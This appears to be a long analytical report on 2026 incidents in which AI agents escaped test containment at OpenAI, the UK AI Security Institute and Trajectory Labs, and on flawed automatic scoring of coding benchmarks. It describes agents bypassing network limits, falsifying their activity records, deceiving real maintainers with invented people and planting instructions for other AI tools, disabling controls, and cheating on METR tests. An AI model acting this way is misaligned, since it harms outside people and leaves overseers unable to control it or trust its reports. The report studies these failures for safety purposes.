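The claim is plausible. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and they had regained internet access about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server, so a monitor had plenty of evidence to find. Such a retrospective test can show that the evidence was in the record, that a particular program recognises it, and how early it does so. It is much weaker evidence of how the program will perform on the next incident.

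One problem is that the monitor's designers already knew what it needed to catch. OpenAI says that for its retrospective reviews it used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall (its detection rate) on the kinds of behaviour in this incident. It has not said how much of that improvement went into the system behind the "more than a day" claim. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor on one past incident, and each has an independent 20% chance of catching any given incident. The chance that at least one version catches this one is almost 99%. The developer can then truthfully say that this version would have raised the alarm, even though it would still miss four out of five new incidents.

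The claim also comes without a false alarm rate. A monitor that paged someone about every run of a hacking test would have caught this breach too. OpenAI says that its production filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but those filters are meant to detect hacking, which the test requires. To judge the monitor, a reader would need to know how often it would have flagged runs in which the agents attacked only their assigned targets.

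"More than a day" is also hard to interpret. It could mean 25 hours or three days, and OpenAI does not specify which early activity would have triggered the page. A page would not have stopped anything by itself, either. On 27 June, the security staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the test, and let the run continue.

No outsider has confirmed the claim. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreed scope excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked and confirming the statements in its report. In a more convincing test, testers would freeze the monitor and run it on a mix of ordinary runs and incidents that nobody had used to design it. They would page staff who did not know which were which.

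Any such test also needs reliable records. The investigators found that agents had deliberately falsified some activity records in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they saw were easy to spot, and they did not see agents successfully alter the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts, so this finding does not overturn the published timeline. But it shows that the system under test partly writes its own transcript. Investigators should therefore compare the transcript with logs that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic records kept on a separate machine, and give those logs more weight if the two disagree.

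### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Its new rules prohibit indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk workloads, which addresses the weakness in the original design.

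OpenAI also extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that involved tools. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI set two 30-minute limits for escalating concerns and stopping activity. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets both limits, the activity can continue for an hour, plus the time the monitoring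 takes to detect it. That is still much faster than the response on 19 July, and short compared with the 13 hours in which agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

The pause rule reverses the June default, under which the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Its effect on the 27 June decision would have depended on what counts as a false alarm. The scan and the misuse of the package service were both real, so a strict reading would have required the responders to pause. But if an alarm counts as false because "it's only the hacking test", the same staff could have made the same decision without breaking the rule. OpenAI's planned escalation framework should make that reading harder to justify, because it will list attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs as possible triggers.

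OpenAI is also building tools that let responders halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart rule matters because the tests resumed on 7 July although nobody had combined what different parts of the company knew.

OpenAI did some of this work during a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The breach was only part of the reason, as OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities under its own safety framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026).

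### The incident of 20 September

About a month after that announcement, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. It then found a supporting network service that could still reach the internet and used it to send questions to the chatbot. OpenAI attributed this to a gap in its filtering of address lookups.

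OpenAI had a safety case for the run, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (the containment assumption) and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (the detection assumption).

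The containment assumption was wrong because a service inside the boundary had an outside connection, much as in July. OpenAI says that two safeguards now block this route and that either one alone would have stopped the agent. This implies that nothing blocked the route before. OpenAI had described two layers of network isolation in August, but two layers provide redundancy only on routes that both cover.

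The detection assumption proved more accurate. An alert reached a human reviewer, who acknowledged it. But the run did not stop automatically as staff expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was in the most severe class, that was five times the limit OpenAI had set for deciding whether to pause. The episode also shows a risk of automatic shutdowns, which is that people who expect a system to stop dangerous runs may assume a run is acceptable if the system does not stop it.

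OpenAI abandoned the model involved, although Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty may make a model less likely to repeat the behaviour, but it comes after the agent has acted.

Rediff described the incident as less severe than earlier ones, and the known consequences were small. The agent sent a chatbot 18 questions after its first successful test. Staff ended the run within hours of the alert. The changes made since July had therefore improved detection, but they had not made the boundary reliable or the stop automatic.

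### The second pause and the October tests

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the announcement came hours after the disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one of them, agents took freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

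OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided only later to pause everything else, so the wider pause was shorter than 11 days.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing, and reports more results from tests in which the company's own agents attacked its defences. Besides escaping from virtual machines, the agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. These tests were stronger than the replays of past incidents because they revealed failures that OpenAI had not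 known about.

OpenAI wrote that it found no internet route "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that take more effort or routes that the monitors would see. For the visible routes, safety still depends on the monitor working and on someone stopping the run in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, and that they had not verified OpenAI's repair.

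The known extent of the problem has also grown as OpenAI has searched its records. On 28 July, it reported that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more in other tests. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents. The two counts cover different things, and some of the later cases may be minor, but an estimate based on what OpenAI knew in July would have missed most of those organisations.

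## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with open internet access

Anthropic and OpenAI both believed they had cut their test agents off from the open internet, but AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. The agents that acted against real people in July 2026 had therefore not broken out of containment. Each agent ran inside a virtual machine that kept it away from the institute's other systems, and none tried to get past that barrier. However, the virtual machines protected only AISI, and there was no similar protection for everyone else on the internet.

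AISI assumed that the agents would keep to the task and did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online. It said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled misuse filters.

### The test and the 19 actions

The test began on 25 July and compared a new cyber range with one already in use. Cyber ranges are practice networks that imitate an organisation's real systems. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made 122 runs in total. OpenAI described the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a final flag. The prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not.

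When AISI reviewed the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented people to vouch for its code and wrote to real people to persuade them to run it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

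GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved real accounts and services outside the range. In one, it put attack code on the public internet, but the setup did not work.

AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. According to Scientific American, the institute considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

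### Who noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged an unusual kind of data transfer leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the attack on the open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had taken more than five hours to begin stopping its runs.

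Detection was much slower than the response. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI's timeline of the most serious case, which Willison reproduced, covers 34.5 hours. The alert also depended partly on luck, because the agent triggered it by using a type of traffic to get around a website's restrictions, not by attacking the project. An agent that didn't need that traffic could have deceived the same people without triggering the alert.

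People outside AISI did the most to limit the damage. A maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment and warned others that it was malware. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. After the warning, it posted a denial and an endorsement from one of its invented people. The agent was therefore still running after an outsider had identified the attack, probably before AISI did. Neither the maintainer nor the member of the public knew that a government test depended on their caution. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

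AISI had no real-time monitor designed for this test. It also misconfigured the task prompt in several runs, so the agent wrongly treated the challenge as impossible to solve within its scope. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and Anthropic's incidents fit that view. But the misconfigured prompts do not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs it went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

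### Why the counts are not a rate per model

Most of Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions came from one agent pursuing one plan to get its code accepted, so the average of 0.4 per run over 43 runs means little. Each new message or invented person could add to the count. The total therefore depends on how long that agent kept going and how finely AISI divided its conduct into separate actions.

Counting affected runs avoids this problem. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). If all the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to misbehave, a split at least this uneven against Mythos 5 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions began with a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6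 Sol could not have taken that action in the same way if AISI had tested it alone.

The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. If their 44 runs were split about evenly, each model had roughly nine. A model with a one-in-four chance of misbehaving in each run would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about one time in 13.

AISI researchers later made a better comparison in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports tests of eight models on 100 different hacking challenges with no connection to the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task in 60% of samples. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. These figures support the view that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. They do not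 predict how often it would occur in ordinary use, because every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, the kind of situation where problems had arisen before.

### A risk judgement that outlived its basis

AISI admitted that it was slow to reconsider accepting the risk of open internet access. By the July test, it had published evidence against both reasons a tester might have had for accepting that risk: that models lacked the skill to do much harm, and that they would keep to the task.

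AISI measures a model's hacking ability partly by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had significantly outperformed even the faster trend. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both cyber ranges in that round of testing.

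If the doubling time is d months, the time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d).

Over a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a tester who reviewed the risk once a year would, by the end of the year, be relying on a judgement about models with about a sixth of the current time horizon. To review the risk each time the horizon doubled, the tester would have to shorten the interval from eight months to less than five. Fixed review dates do not adjust to faster growth, but a rule that reopens the question whenever a model beats the forecast would have triggered a review by May.

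On 21 July, four days before the test began, AISI published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is far less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it showed that agents were already departing from the tasks AISI had set them.

Skill and conduct are also harder to separate than they look. The chance that an agent does harm is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt),

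and greater skill can raise both factors, because a model that expects to fail may not try. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this in the models' written reasoning. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the simulations, yet its reasoning gives little assurance that it would hold back if the attack were easier. Opus 5 and several others mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A tester who looked only at the number of attacks could not tell these two kinds of restraint apart, and only restraint of the second kind would be likely to survive an increase in skill.

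AISI's follow-up experiments suggest that asking the models beforehand would not have revealed that they would attack. The researchers recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts to the agent's summary of its work so far, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked.

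An explicit ban helped but did not always work. When AISI also added a section to the agent's summary telling it not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. In Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7, a ban always worked, but the experiments used different models, and a model may give a ban in its summary less weight than an instruction from the operator.

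### Live access or a closed network

The main argument for live access is that tests without it may underestimate how dangerous an agent is, because the agent cannot use the internet as a real attacker would. Testers could then wrongly judge a model safe and leave the public exposed to it.

Models may also notice that a closed test is artificial. In the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their recreation of the July incident because they could not confidently interpret its behaviour there. A model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it believes its victims are fictional, or behave better if it realises its conduct is being tested. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the purpose of the test more often, and the researchers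 could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

Live access doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the situation as real, and a mistake on a real network can hurt someone. During the July incident, Mythos 5 was dealing with real people but wrote that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often supported this claim with poor reasoning, for example by treating the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

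For that reason, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that testers must enforce network limits and be able to see when an agent crosses them. An agent with an open-ended goal, working tools and realistic surroundings may act the same way whether its target is simulated or real. In a statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the summer's incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

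AISI's simulations support the case for closed tests. They reproduced the behaviour without risk to anyone and showed that it occurred in several models, including one that AISI had not tested in July. Once testers know about a behaviour, they can measure it in a closed environment. Defenders of live access can fairly reply that the researchers knew what to simulate only because of the incident, but that does not justify exposing people who have not agreed to take part.

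AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could fetch tools. Testers can permit this without giving agents full internet access by allowing only approved sources. The institute already used such controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. The approved sources also need checking, as OpenAI's package service showed.

AISI will also stop granting internet access by default and will require staff to justify it each time. This rule addresses the failure to reconsider an old judgement, because staff will have to revisit the decision before every test. It could still become a formality if staff copied the previous test's reasons. AISI did not specify what counts as a sufficient reason or who decides when it announced the rule. It could reasonably require staff to name the question that a test without internet access could not answer.

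OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British ministers have since announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A near-miss rule could matter in cases like AISI's, where investigators found no harm and a less open organisation might not have reported the incident.

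### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Eleven weeks after AISI published its lessons, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, gave agents access to a live website and lost control of them. The company wanted to know whether agents would misbehave when given an impossible task, so it asked them to retrieve the official answers to nonexistent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The prompt repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

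The fullest account of what followed is in TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website for administrator credentials and confidential test records. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number as 80, possibly because it covers a larger part of the experiment. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

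Epoch noticed the activity on its own. It set up a decoy for the agents to query and a channel for messaging its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the problem separately by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. As in the Hugging Face breach, the target recognised the attack while it was happening and heard from the tester only afterwards.

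The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Trajectory Labs then added restrictions as the agents got past the earlier ones.

| Stage | What stood between the agents and Epoch's live site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | No effective barrier | About 40 agents probed the site |
| 23 October | A local copy, with traffic redirected to it | Some agents recognised the copy and reached the live site |
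| After that | A block on the addresses they had used | An agent reached the live site again |
| After that | A block on all direct connections | An agent obtained public content from the site indirectly |
| From 26 October | No barrier, with Epoch's consent | More than 65,000 further requests |
| Final tests | No network connection at all | No reported contact with the live site |

The agents got past every partial restriction. Each one closed the route that agents had just used and left others open, much as OpenAI's repairs to its package service had done in July. Testers who block everything by default need to identify only what the task requires, rather than every route an agent might use. The agents also shared attack methods on a message board they had made, so a restriction that stopped one agent could fail once another had found a way around it.

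Epoch's consent made the later live tests fairer to Epoch, but it could consent only for itself, and agents with open internet access could still have turned to somebody else's systems.

In the final tests, Trajectory Labs installed a fake control that appeared to block the network, and the agents disabled it in all three completed runs. This gave them no access to anything because there was no network behind the control. Containment did not depend on the agents' behaviour, which had not improved. TecnoAndroid's claim that even complete isolation did not stop the agents is therefore misleading.

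The case also weakens the idea that AISI's incident happened mainly because the institute disabled misuse filters. Trajectory Labs left Google's built-in protections on, and the agents still attacked a real organisation. Both tests set demanding goals. AISI accidentally made its task look impossible in some runs, while Trajectory Labs did so deliberately.

Trajectory Labs had less excuse than AISI for trusting its agents to stay within bounds, because its experiment was designed to test whether they would. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have obtained Epoch's permission first and set up more protections. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. It now recommends strict isolation for tests of this kind even when the task has nothing to do with hacking,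 as in its own test, which asked for the answers to mathematics problems.

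## Automatic scoring of AI coding tests

A test can stay safely contained and still give a wrong result. In most AI coding tests, a program runs the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong without human review, and reports the percentage it marked right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and OpenAI also uses them in safety decisions. Both uses rely on a version of the detection assumption, that the scoring program rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked several of the best-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found many problems for which this assumption was false.

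### How a program scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, someone had reported a fault, called an issue, and a developer had fixed it and supplied tests for the fix. The benchmark reuses that history in four steps:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.
2. It proposes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests.
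3. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken something else.
4. A second program reads the test log. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both sets passed.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge any patch a model might propose, which is much harder.

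### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

A wrong answer passes when the tests leave out the case in which it fails. One SWE-bench issue concerns how Django, a toolkit for building websites, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developer's fix converts it. The original test used only a password that was already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a test with other kinds of password and found 25 patches that had passed without making the conversion.

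A correct patch fails when the tests require something the issue did not mention. One issue, for example, was a request to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A patch that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails before the tests check its behavior.

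Like a monitor, a test suite has a detection rate r (here, the share of wrong patches it rejects) and a false alarm rate f (the share of right ones it rejects). If a model truly solves a share s of the problems, its reported score is

score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − r).

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out in the score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the tests wrongly reject 10 of its 60 correct solutions and wrongly accept 10 of its 40 incorrect ones. The score is still 60%, which is correct, although one in six of the solutions that passed is wrong.

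### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024. To filter out unfair problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the developer's own fix. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other flawed problems had different faults.

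The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of 500 problems that the audit covered, which were ones models often failed. Such a sample will contain an unusually large share of unfair tests, because if tests reject right answers, even very capable models will keep failing the problem. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so flawed problems could explain most of the gap between the best score and 100%.

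The same choice of sample made the audit poor at finding tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI looked at problems that models failed, and lenient tests let models pass.

A model can also pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer, so consistent success on a problem doesn't prove that its tests are fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's public release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

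OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation that tracks models on a public dashboard, also adopted it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* promised "a clearer signal" of advanced coding ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and in a separate review, experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered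 the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no others scores 70%. The best published pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a third explanation, reporting that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

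### FrontierMath's answer key

FrontierMath has a simpler form of the same problem. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares the result with a stored solution. The answers are large numbers or complex objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one correctly. But if the stored solution is wrong, the script will reject every right answer.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch then had people check the set and released the corrected version on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and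 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

The benchmark had grown since 2024, but its newest and hardest problems do not explain the difference, because the error rate was about 43% without them. A more likely reason is that checking takes so much time. Most of these problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who doesn't work through the whole solution can easily miss a mistake. OpenAI made the related point about its coding audit that better models have made such faults much easier to find.

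### Rechecking answers that had passed

OpenAI's first audit began with failures, while four other studies began with patches that had passed the tests, so they could find wrong answers that the tests had accepted.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench problems. If a patch and the developer's fix behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. The team also repaired the program that reads the test log, which sometimes read a comment as a test name. Across two versions of SWE-bench, they found 345 wrong patches that had been marked as passes. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems listed for SWE-bench Verified and 18 of the 44 listed for the other version.

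SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) took patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench and ran all of the developers' tests on them, and 7.8% failed. Wang and colleagues then generated tests to find differences in behavior between each patch and the developer's fix, and examined a sample of the patches that differed. One patch was supposed to stop a program from wrongly rejecting real coordinates as imaginary. It turned off the check in that situation, so the program also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that this raised the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

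In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not run. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, a form of planted fault, and then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the existing tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

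Stronger tests can also be unfair. In 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests in *SWE-ABS* required details of the developer's fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Without those 53 problems, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total instead of 20%.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, they reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency, so a 34% approval rate counted as 50%. After the adjustment, approval rates were still about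 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed.

| Recheck of SWE-bench Verified | Share of passing patches rejected | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests from *UTBoost*, rerun on the top 30 systems | 1% | 24 systems moved; rank correlation 0.98 |
| All developer tests, generated tests and manual review (Wang and colleagues) | 11% (estimate) | Not reported |
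| Tests aimed at unrun code and planted wrong patches (*SWE-ABS*) | 20% | All 30 systems moved; rank correlation 0.82 |
| Review by maintainers (METR) | About half | Not reported |

The first three figures rise as the methods become more thorough, much as Anthropic found a fourth incident when it widened its search. They also cover different systems, so they do not measure one fixed error rate. The METR figure also uses a different standard, since maintainers rejected some working patches because the code was untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. METR also noted that the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

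METR found that the tests rejected few correct answers. Maintainers in its study reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. This is consistent with OpenAI's 59.4% figure, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had repeatedly failed, and a patch can be wrong even if the tests are unfair.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass by taking a shortcut that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

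METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

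| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If METR had not noticed the cheating, its standard calculation would have produced the last figure, about 24 times the first. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* found the lowest estimate roughly level with the earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6.

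None of the three methods produces the number METR wanted. When a model cheats on a task, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counted as success.

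METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This was reasonable, but the other scores could have the same weakness if they were marked automatically and not checked for cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this made the behaviour easy to catch. It warned that a later model that appeared to misbehave much less might have learned to evade detection.

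### When automatic scores are good enough

Automatic scoring applies the same rules to thousands of patches at low cost, and other researchers can repeat the test. Human review is expensive and inconsistent. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had once accepted. METR does not argue against using benchmarks to compare models.

A flawed scoring program can still rank systems correctly. The earlier formula can be rearranged as

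score = (1 − r) + s(r − f).

Suppose automatic scoring accepts a share r of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones. If r and f are the same for every system, and r is larger than f, a system that solves more problems always gets a higher score, though the errors shrink the differences between systems. With r at 80% and f at 10%, systems that truly solve 60% and 50% of the problems score 52% and 45%, which are both too low but in the right order.

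The ranking can change if the scoring errors favour one system. If the tests caught only 60% of the weaker system's wrong answers, it would score 65% and move ahead. This could happen if it had memorised some of the fixes, or if its mistakes were in areas the tests barely cover.

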